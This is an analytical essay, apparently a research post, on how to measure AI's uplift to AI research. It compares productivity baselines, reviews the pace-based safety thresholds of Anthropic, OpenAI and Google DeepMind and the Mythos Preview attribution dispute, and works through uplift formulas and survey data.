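The 1.54x is a ratio of two medians, which can differ from the typical person's gain. For example, three people's multipliers over no AI could go from 1.0x to 2.0x, from 1.3x to 1.5x and from 2.0x to 2.2x. The median would rise from 1.3x to 2.0x, as it did in the survey, but two of the three people would have gained only 10% to 15%. To find the typical gain from newer tools, researchers have to calculate each person's gain before taking the median, or ask people about it directly.

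Dividing one year's multiplier by another's cancels out exaggeration if people exaggerate by the same proportion in both years. If they report 1.3x and 2x but overstate both by a quarter, the true figures are 1.04x and 1.6x, and the gain from one year to the next is still 1.54x. But METR's respondents were remembering one year, describing another and predicting a third, and they may not have been equally optimistic about all three.

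Subtraction is much more sensitive to the baseline. The AI Futures Project's update extrapolates coding uplift minus 1, which is the extra output that AI provides as a share of output in the comparison case. The project cites surveys of Anthropic's staff in which coding uplift rose over seven months from 1.25x, a median for heavy users of the company's coding tool, to the 4x for Mythos Preview. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened this doubling time to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend.

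If the baseline had instead been an older tool that already made the staff 1.2x as productive as they were with no AI, the same history would give multipliers of 1.04x and 3.33x. Uplift minus 1 would have grown 56-fold, doubling about every five weeks. The growth looks faster because uplift minus 1 is zero at the cut-off by definition, and any later gain is large compared with a number close to zero. If uplift minus 1 grows exponentially when measured against no AI, it cannot also do so when measured against the tools of 2024. A forecaster who extrapolates it has to keep the baseline used to estimate the doubling time.

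### Which question each multiplier answers

A laboratory deciding whether to buy a new tool should compare it with the tool it already has. Suppose 100 researchers produce as much with their present AI as 200 would with none, and a new tool would raise this to 250. The purchase would increase output by 25%, and the laboratory should weigh the price against that increase. The new tool's 2.5x multiplier over no AI would make the purchase look three times as valuable as it is, because it includes the work of 150 extra researchers, 100 of whom the old tool already supplies.

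The 25% is misleading for someone who wants to know how far automation has come. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that losing AI altogether would have reduced the value of their work by half in 2026 and would reduce it by 60% in 2027, so their estimated dependence on AI grows even though the rolling multiplier falls from 1.54x to 1.25x. A multiplier over no AI captures this dependence. A multiplier over the tools of a fixed date leaves out whatever AI had contributed by then, so it is better suited to measuring how much has changed since that date, for instance since someone published a forecast.

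A rolling multiplier also depends on how often the baseline moves. If a company releases a model every three months and each makes its researchers 1.2x as productive as the one before, every release looks like a modest improvement, but after four releases the researchers are more than twice as productive as a year earlier (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07). At this rate, a safety threshold of 2x would never trigger if the company compared each model only with its predecessor.

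## The case for comparing with the progress that would otherwise have happened

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set a safety threshold that depends on how fast AI is improving. They compare the current pace with an earlier one, or with the pace they would expect today if AI did not help with the research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that if AI research speeds up a great deal, new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than the company can identify and reduce them. A laboratory that produces a new generation of models every four weeks instead of every twenty has a fifth of the time to test each one, whether the speed comes from AI, new chips or a clever idea. A large gain in productivity would not cause this problem if researchers spent the saved time waiting for experiments to finish and the models improved no faster than before.

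Pace is also easier to observe than productivity. Anyone can plot the test results of released models against their release dates. Nobody has to give up AI for a trial or imagine working without it, and the measurement doesn't get harder as people come to depend on AI. A capability trend reflects every bottleneck between faster work and better models, so using it requires no formula for converting one into the other. Anthropic and Greenblatt gave estimates that differed eightfold for the labor uplift needed to double the pace of progress, but they could check whether the pace had doubled without resolving that disagreement.

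### A past pace and a projected pace

There are two versions of this baseline. A past pace is the rate at which AI improved during some earlier period, such as 2018 to 2024. A projected pace is the rate at which AI would be improving today, with today's staff and computing power, if AI did not help with the research. The two are related as follows:

speedup over the past pace = speedup over the projected pace × (projected pace ÷ past pace)

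The term in brackets rises when laboratories buy more chips, hire more people or make an important discovery, and falls as new ideas become harder to find. Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points a year before AI began to help with research. The table shows three ways things might have gone since then.

| What has changed | Projected pace without AI | Actual pace | Speedup over the past | Speedup over the projection |
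|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs grew faster, and AI did not help | 20 | 20 | 2x | 1x |
| Training runs grew faster, and AI helped | 15 | 20 | 2x | 1.33x |
| Ideas became harder to find, and AI made up for it | 5 | 10 | 1x | 2x |

Someone who looked only at the trend might credit AI with a doubling that came entirely from larger training runs, or might see a steady trend and conclude that AI contributed nothing, even though progress would have halved without it.

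The projected pace gives the right answer in all three cases, but it can't be measured directly. Estimating it requires imagining a world without AI, and the past pace was attractive because it avoided that. Forecasting models include such an estimate, the human-only path.

### The forecast of a threefold acceleration

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used a past pace as the baseline in their August 2025 pilot study. They asked whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did from 2018 to 2024, which is a very high bar. If effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it grew a millionfold over those six years, and matching that in two years would take 1,000-fold growth a year.

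To judge such a forecast, someone must decide when two very different models perform equally well. METR notes that earlier work often compared models by how accurately they predict text, which misses the gains from later stages of training, such as those that teach a model to reason. The study instead imagined a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to compare the models' economic value. Effective compute is therefore harder to observe than a benchmark score, even for existing models.

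The eight experts on AI forecasting gave the acceleration a median probability of 20%. The ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, gave it 8%. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much. They thought progress was most likely to accelerate in post-training, the training a model gets after the first and largest stage.

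METR also asked how these probabilities would change if AI reached various research milestones. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, since many of them already expected that by 2027. The participating experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

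The study also bears on the premise that pace is what matters for risk. Participants estimated the chances of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them remained. Superforecasters pointed to physical and technical barriers and expected people to intervene. People who agree about the pace of AI can therefore still disagree widely about the danger, so the argument from pace to risk needs evidence beyond a capability trend.

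These results are only suggestive, because there were 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also saw signs that some participants had understood the acceleration differently. METR's own summary describes the threefold speedup in two ways. The formal question uses growth from 2018 to 2024, but the introduction describes each year bringing as much improvement as the past three years, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. These descriptions match only if AI improved equally fast in both periods, which it probably did not.

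### What the companies compare with

Anthropic also used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline at first. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, described a doubled pace as AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI's aggregate capabilities, and rewrote the definition.

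Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer names any years. Anthropic would now have to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and also at twice the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research and not from extra staff, computing power or general productivity, so that further acceleration seems likely. In Anthropic's example, effective compute that normally grows ninefold a year would have to grow about 81-fold.

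Anthropic is therefore using both versions of the baseline, and it has to double the faster of the two:

actual pace ≥ 2 × the larger of (past pace, projected pace without AI)

None of the three cases in the table above would meet this condition. If larger training runs alone doubled the pace, the projected pace would have doubled too. If AI only made up for a shortage of new ideas, the actual pace would be no faster than in the past. The condition is reasonable for a threshold about the speed of new risks, but a company can stay below that threshold while AI is responsible for half of its progress.

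"The rate we'd expect" could also be read to include the help Anthropic expects from AI. An acceleration would then count only if it exceeded the company's forecast. Anthropic seems unlikely to have intended this, since the threshold would become harder to reach as the company expected more help from AI.

The choice of baseline could already matter. In its October assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at twice their earlier pace and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. If the other 20% would have happened anyway, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the earlier one, and the actual pace would be 1.67 times that (2 ÷ 1.2). On these figures, Anthropic has doubled its earlier pace but not the pace it would have had without AI. METR's range of 1.1x to 2.9x is wide enough that the true figure could be above or below a doubling on either baseline.

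OpenAI has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model would reach the lower one, called High, if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". This is a comparison between workers, like the ones with a fixed cut-off year, and the researchers in the comparison presumably keep their 2024 tools. The higher threshold, called Critical, is based on the pace of progress in 2024. A model would reach it by bringing about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took that year, and keeping this up for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

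In version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the lower of two thresholds for AI research applies once AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because people have used a model to speed up the work. The baseline is a past rate of progress, but the company does not say which years it covers or how large an acceleration would be substantial. The company can use information about its own progress, as well as tests of its models, to decide whether it has reached the threshold.

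| Threshold | Baseline | Required change |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Forecasting Research Institute study | Growth in effective compute, 2018 to 2024 | 3x |
| Anthropic | The faster of the expected pace and the best extended past pace, both without significant AI help | 2x |
| OpenAI, High | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | A capable assistant for each |
| OpenAI, Critical | Time needed for equivalent progress in 2024 | 5x |
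| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | "Historical rates" | "Substantially" faster |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for AI that could take over the work of human researchers at a comparable cost. These thresholds depend on what a model can do, so they don't require a baseline rate of progress.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objects that 5x is too permissive when Anthropic uses 2x. It adds that OpenAI has not defined a "generational improvement" or said how many months count as several, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators. The complaint about definitions is the strongest, because without a measure of equivalent progress nobody can tell whether a new model is one generation ahead or half of one. The 5x and 2x figures are harder to compare,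 because OpenAI's multiplies the 2024 pace of progress and Anthropic's multiplies a different, partly hypothetical pace.

The critique proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body judges that AI can succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months. This would be easier to check because it replaces a rate of progress with a fixed level of ability. But it would apply to a model at that level even if AI was improving slowly and there was plenty of time to prepare.

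A threshold based on pace can also be reached late. If OpenAI produced a new generation every four weeks, three would have arrived by the time it could confirm three months of acceleration. OpenAI calls the fivefold pace a lagging indicator and also has a leading one, a research agent with superhuman ability. Anthropic can act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed.

OpenAI may not keep its reference year. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

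### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Attribution became a practical question in April 2026. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The scores had risen along a straight line for some time, and Mythos Preview scored well above that line.

Anthropic calculated the change in slope by splitting the trend at different models. With the break at Opus 4.5, the index's growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a speedup of about 1.9x. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.3x. The past pace is almost the same in both calculations. The uncertainty is in the current pace, because the new trend consists of only a few models released within months of each other, and one unusually good model has a large effect on it.

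This is a good reason to measure pace over several generations, as Anthropic does for the past rate in its threshold. If a single jump like this one counted as the fastest past rate, Anthropic would have to double a pace of 67.4 points a year to reach the threshold.

Anthropic argued that AI had not caused the jump. It had interviewed the people involved and was confident that the advances it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic acknowledged that this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, because the research details were commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

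The interviews are good evidence about who came up with the main ideas, but weaker evidence about how much later the model would have arrived without AI. A person might have had time to develop an idea because AI had fixed the bugs in an earlier experiment, and "the gains we can identify" may not include such help.

Another argument was that if AI had caused the change in slope, it would have been an earlier model, not Mythos Preview, the model under assessment. Greenblatt thought this was backward, because if less capable models had already sped up research a great deal, a more capable one should be expected to speed it up even more. He described this as a minor or moderate problem with the assessment, and he did not claim that AI had caused the jump. His reply still seems right for a threshold that covers accelerations Anthropic expects as well as those it has observed, since a speedup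 from earlier models is some reason to expect one from the new model.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations for the result. It could be a fluke. Anthropic could have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. AI could be learning general skills for long tasks, which would keep raising its scores on tests of those tasks. Or AI could have made the researchers much more productive.

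Mythos Preview appeared to represent about six months of progress in two, or 3x the usual pace. Todd thought AI's help was too small to explain the whole jump. He estimated that AI had increased labor productivity about 1.6x, which would speed up overall progress by only 1.2x. Even the staff's figure of 4x for productivity would speed up progress by less than 2x by Anthropic's estimate, so AI could explain only part of the jump on either set of numbers.

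Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke or extra compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model perhaps five times as large. If so, Anthropic had brought forward some of its future progress and could not keep increasing the size of its training runs so quickly. The cause of an acceleration therefore matters even to someone who only cares about pace. An increase in compute that a company can't repeat gives a temporary gain, while AI that speeds up research can help build better AI, which speeds up research again.

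The jump was also less clear when outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public version of the index, which put Mythos Preview roughly on trend. Todd suspected that Anthropic's version gave more weight to coding and other long tasks. A reader pointed out that the conversion used the same Anthropic data and just placed the model alongside OpenAI's and Google's models. Anthropic had been behind on the index, so part of its rapid progress may have been catching up. The speedup can therefore depend on whether the baseline is one company's past pace or the whole field's.

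Later that month, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which returned to the old trend, so the steeper slope had not continued to the next release. Opus 4.7 came too soon after Mythos Preview to show much about whether that model was speeding up research.

### An acceleration with another cause

The longer record does contain a lasting change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to the results of four capability measures, including a straight line and a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It tested each curve by fitting it to older results and checking how well it predicted newer ones, mainly over the following six months.

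Epoch AI first had to choose a scale for each measure. One measure was METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If the time horizon doubles every six months, it grows by more hours each year, but the number of doublings per year stays the same. Whether progress has accelerated therefore depends on whether a steady pace means a constant gain in hours or a constant rate of doubling. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so regular doublings appear as a straight line and only faster doublings count as acceleration.

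The Epoch Capabilities Index, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines did best across the three measures, with one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so the exact rate is uncertain.

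AI research assistants probably didn't cause the acceleration that began in 2024. In the informal survey that Lifland cited, researchers at leading companies put AI's effect on their companies' pace at about 1.15x around the end of that year. Epoch AI connects the acceleration with the arrival of reasoning models, which coincided with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power for each answer. AI may be responsible for some of the later progress, but people developed the methods that started the acceleration. Someone who compared the 2025 pace with the 2023 pace could have found a doubling and wrongly attributed it to automated research.

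This also affects the thresholds. If the older pace is 1 and the pace of reasoning models is 2.5, the middle of Epoch AI's range, then twice the older pace is 2 and twice the newer pace is 5. AI had already passed 2 on these three measures when Epoch AI published its analysis. Anthropic's current wording points to the higher figure if the first years of reasoning models count as years without significant AI contributions. A company that picks a later date for when those contributions became significant could therefore end up with a threshold 2.5 times as high.

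The fourth measure, an index that Epoch AI built from the machine learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no external tools. AI companies have not focused their training on such conditions, which may be why progress there has not accelerated. The analysis could also have missed a change, because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

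The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can easily train models with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress on other abilities may not have sped up as much. "The pace of AI" is then an average over the abilities someone chose to test, so a company could double it on one set of benchmarks but not on another.

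### A steady trend that may hide AI's help

Google DeepMind published its own assessment in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). The company found no significant speedup in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute.

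The steady index is good evidence that Google DeepMind's models were not improving much faster than before, but much weaker evidence that AI was contributing little. If ideas had become harder to find, the company might have needed AI just to maintain its usual pace, as in the last row of the first table. The 88% figure doesn't establish that AI was contributing little either, because a programmer who spends ten minutes guiding AI through a change that used to take two hours has still contributed to it, while working 12 times as fast.

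In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors. Kavukcuoglu may have been making a different comparison from the one behind the October finding, which his claim seems to contradict. AI can be a major factor in a company's gains, compared with what the company would have achieved without it, even if those gains arrive no faster than in earlier years.

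He may also have had more recent work in mind, or the frequency of releases, which the article links to AI's help. More frequent releases do not necessarily mean faster progress. If a company switches from releasing a 12-point improvement every six months to a 6-point improvement every three months, its index still rises by 24 points a year. Epoch AI also ran its analysis on daily values, interpolated between releases, so that a busier release schedule would not look like an acceleration.

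To find out how much AI contributed, Google DeepMind would need to estimate how fast its index would have risen with the same staff and computing power but no AI. METR attempted something similar at Anthropic. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold does not require such an estimate as long as the index keeps rising at its historical rate. At that rate, the company would be below the threshold even if Kavukcuoglu is right that AI is a major factor.

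## Whether the comparison covers old tasks or new ones

Estimating what a laboratory would have achieved without AI requires an assumption about what its staff would have worked on, because AI changes which tasks people choose as well as how fast they do them. A researcher who used to write two scripts a week might now write ten, along with a dashboard and some checks that nobody used to do. The multiplier could be based on how much less time the original two scripts take now, or on how long all of this week's work would have taken without AI. The second method usually gives a larger multiplier, and the increase in the value of the researcher's work tends to lie between the two.

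### Three uplifts and their order

In May 2026 METR published a note by Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill that states this as an inequality:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The old tasks are the ones someone would do on a typical day without AI, such as a working day in 2021. The new tasks are the ones they do on a typical day now, including any that don't involve AI.

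*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the formulas. Let t0 be the hours a task takes without AI and t1 the hours with AI. Let x0 be how many times a day the person does the task without AI, and x1 how many times with AI. Σ means the sum over all tasks.

uplift on old tasks = Σ(t0 × x0) ÷ Σ(t1 × x0)

uplift on new tasks = Σ(t0 × x1) ÷ Σ(t1 × x1)

uplift in value = value of the new output ÷ value of the old output

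Value here can be anything the person is trying to maximise, such as profit or the number of papers. Greenblatt's current work acceleration corresponds to uplift on new tasks, and his serial labor acceleration is close to uplift in value.

The inequality rests on two main assumptions. The first is that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value, both with and without AI. The second is constant returns, which means that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

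Suppose AI lets someone finish a day's worth of their old tasks in half a day. In a full day they could do them all twice, which would double the value of their output. If they choose a different mix of tasks, it must be worth at least as much, so the uplift in value is at least 2x. Suppose also that the new tasks would take three days without AI. Without AI, the person could have done a third of them in one day, for a third of the value. They chose the old tasks instead, so those must have been worth at least a third as much as the new ones, and the uplift is at most 3x.

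Economists use the same reasoning to measure the cost of living, with prices in place of hours and a household's budget in place of the working day. If chicken becomes cheaper, an index that uses the old shopping basket (a Laspeyres index) understates how much the household gains, because it leaves out the switch from beef to chicken. An index that uses the new basket (a Paasche index) overstates the gain, because it counts savings on extra chicken that the household wouldn't have bought at the old price. Cunningham and Whitfill credit A. A. Konüs with showing in 1924 that the true change lies between the two.

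Their worked example is a software engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still divides the day equally, and finishes four documents and eight pull requests. The old tasks, four of each, would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new tasks, four documents and eight pull requests, take eight hours with AI and would take 12 without it, an uplift of 50%. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%.

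In a more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer used to finish four documents and 0.8 of a pull request each day, and now finishes four of each.

| Effect of AI | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests twice as fast | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Pull requests five times as fast | 67% | 124% | 200% |

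When AI helped only a little, the choice of tasks for a survey hardly mattered. In the second row, the same engineer could truthfully report a speedup of 1.67x or 3x, depending on which tasks the survey covered.

### Cadillac tasks

The gap between the speedup on new tasks and the value gained is widest for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. Cunningham and Whitfill call these Cadillac tasks. The name comes from a draft by Cunningham (2026), *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, which compares AI to an invention that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota. A Toyota driver who switches is better off, but by less than the old difference in price, since they had decided the Cadillac wasn't worth the extra money.

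One of the two started building apps for his own use once Claude Code with Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Each app now takes him minutes, where it would once have taken months. Earlier tools had also reduced the time needed, but not by enough for him to bother. He had written almost no personal software before, which suggests that the apps were not worth much to him compared with the time they would have taken. The uplift on new tasks still includes all the time saved.

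This error can be arbitrarily large. In an example from Cunningham's draft, the price of gold falls by 99% and someone starts spending 1% of their income on things made of gold. At the old price, everything they now buy would have cost about twice their income, but they are obviously not twice as rich.

Anthropic gives an example from its own engineering, in which Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that would not otherwise have been done, so they were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

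Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common and partly explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

### When the order breaks down

The inequality can fail if people are wrong about where AI helps, as the developers in METR's first trial were. Suppose AI halves the time documents take and doesn't speed up pull requests, but the engineer believes the reverse and switches to spending two hours on documents and six on pull requests. The old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33x. The new tasks, four documents and six pull requests, would take ten hours without AI, an uplift of 1.25x. With the same square-root formula, value rises by 1.22x, less than either uplift.

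People may also spend time on AI tools now because they expect the practice to help them later. Dividing a job into tasks is somewhat arbitrary, and different divisions give different uplifts. Constant returns are doubtful in research, where the tenth experiment on a question is often worth less than the first. If doubling the number of experiments raises the value of the results by only 50%, the uplift in value can be smaller than the uplift on old tasks.

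The choice of tasks also matters in randomized trials. Developers in METR's trials knew when they listed their tasks that they might be allowed to use AI, so METR thinks the lists fell somewhere between old tasks and new ones. METR found that by late 2025 many developers were also withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which removed some of the newest tasks from the lists. In its November experiment, METR gave everyone the same task, which fixed the task list but left open how much of anyone's job resembles that task.

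### What 349 technical workers reported

METR tried to measure the difference between speed and value in a survey from February to April 2026. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked them one question about speed and three about value, which it defined as whatever they, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

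In one of the value questions, METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, it asked how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. In the third, it asked for a fraction of the value and meant the answer to match the one about months, so an answer of one half would correspond to two months.

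The median of 3x for speed is higher than the 1.4x to 2x for value, as the inequality predicts for new tasks. However, the answers about months and fractions differed noticeably, though they should have been about the same. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because several people have to coordinate, but it wasn't clearly higher. Many respondents probably had no definite figure in mind, so the difference between 1.4x and 2x may have more to do with wording than with AI.

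METR was surprised that speed and value were not further apart. It had expected cases like an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI helped with nothing else, that academic's speedup on new tasks would be 3.9x (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), though the website would add little to their research. Such cases may be rarer than METR thought. People may also have answered the value questions while thinking about speed, which METR says is common.

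The sample is far from representative. METR found participants through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200. METR removed 10 of the 359 respondents for inconsistent answers, and its checks flagged at least one answer from about two-thirds of respondents. Making these checks stricter or looser doesn't affect most of the main results, but it can change the 3x median for speed.

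METR's own staff may have given low answers because they knew about the earlier trial, because they do different work from other respondents, or because they have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, that knowing about the trial made its staff's answers more accurate. If the kind of work they do explains the low answers, those answers are no evidence that other people exaggerated.

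A check of the highest answers gives more direct reason for doubt. Seven people reported gains of at least 10x on two or more value questions. METR looked at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more and had too little information about another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value.

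METR recommends that AI companies define the quantity carefully and ask managers or productivity researchers to estimate it. It guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are thinking about new tasks. Anthropic says the question in the March 2026 poll, which had a median answer of 4x, covered "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". That excludes projects that exist only because of AI, but not extras such as a dashboard added to an existing project. If respondents also left out such extras, 4x would be their uplift on old tasks, and the uplift in value would be at least as high. If they counted the extras, the uplift in value could be much lower than 4x.

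### From eight times the code to a faster researcher

Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per engineer per day doesn't depend on anyone's impressions, but it counts code from both new and old tasks. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

The baseline is also slightly unclear, because the main text compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, while the introduction compares it with 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so the choice among those years makes no difference. But it rose during 2025, reaching 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter, so eight times an average that includes 2025 would be a larger increase than eight times the 2024 level. The introduction is probably loosely worded.

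Kwa's estimate of the gain per researcher, published in July 2026, applies the Cobb-Douglas formula to code and all other work:

output = code^b × other work^(1−b)

Here b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI does not speed up other work, researchers who divide their time in the best way keep spending the same share on coding. The amount of other work stays the same, and if the amount of code rises by a factor M, the researcher's uplift U is

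U = M^b

With M = 8 and b = 0.5, U is 2.83x. The uplift on old tasks is 1.8x, because an eight-hour day of them would take four and a half hours with AI. The uplift on new tasks is 4.5x, because an eight-hour day of them would take 36 hours without AI.

Anthropic polled its staff in the first quarter, when they were producing 5.8 times as much code as before. For that quarter, the model gives uplifts of 1.7x on old tasks, 2.4x in value and 3.4x on new tasks. The staff's median answer of 4x is closest to the figure for new tasks, which fits METR's guess about how the staff understood the question. The match is rough because AI probably helped with other work too, which would raise all three figures.

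### Why substitutability hardly matters

Using an elasticity of substitution other than 1 requires knowing the coding uplift g, meaning how many times more code a researcher produces per hour of coding. If σ is the elasticity, then

U = [b × g^(σ−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Anthropic hasn't published g, but with M = 8 and b = 0.5, the two equations determine both g and U for any given elasticity.

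| Elasticity | Implied coding uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If the elasticity is low, explaining the 8x requires a very high coding uplift, but researchers spend little of their time coding. As the elasticity rises, the required uplift becomes much smaller and researchers end up coding nearly all day, so the two effects almost cancel. Kwa thinks an elasticity below 0.5 is unlikely because it implies that Anthropic's researchers now hardly code. If it were zero, other work would be a strict bottleneck, and researchers would have no reason to produce more than twice as much code.

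The effects cancel so well partly by luck. When the elasticity is near 1, a small change in it alters the logarithm of U by approximately

b(1 − b) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × change in elasticity

The term in square brackets is zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's 8. If engineers produced 30 times as much code, the same equations would give a researcher uplift of 3.5x for an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5x for an elasticity of 2. Kwa's method will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

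The estimate is sensitive to the share of time researchers used to spend coding. The uplift is 2x if that share was a third and 4x if it was two thirds. Kwa chose one half because it was about the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

### How much of the code is worth counting

If b is one half, the uplift is below 2x when the amount of useful code has risen less than fourfold. For that to be true, the 8x figure would only have to overstate the increase by slightly more than a factor of two.

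AI's wordiness could account for most of that. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (between 1.22 and 2.57). Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code. Kwa combines this with a model in which AI speeds up routine code much more than high-stakes code, and gets a researcher uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x. Without the correction for wordiness, the model gives 2.33x to 2.66x.

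Kwa doubts that wordy code inflates the 8x figure by much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and in his experience the later models are not much wordier, so most of the rise from 2.5x to 8x should be real. But he adds that if coding becomes fast enough, researchers may stop reading the code, and nobody would then notice it getting longer.

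Some of the code may be concise but barely useful. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. His model accounts for some of this because each extra piece of code adds less value than the one before, but it doesn't account for people writing code because it has become fun. Code for Anthropic's products may be valuable but contribute nothing to research.

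Nate Rush, also at METR, commented on a draft that a 2x uplift for a single researcher was plausible but that Kwa was drawing too much from one metric. Rush suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, for which Kwa's formula would give an uplift of only 1.6x. Rush was also more concerned than Kwa about changes in who counts as a contributor.

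Kwa still considers an uplift above 2x likely. His calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the 2.83x would become 3.22x, and useful code would only need to have tripled for the uplift to exceed 2x. His case looks reasonable, but it depends much more on the quality of the code than on the elasticity he analysed in detail. Anthropic could settle much of this by sampling its code, which outsiders can't do.

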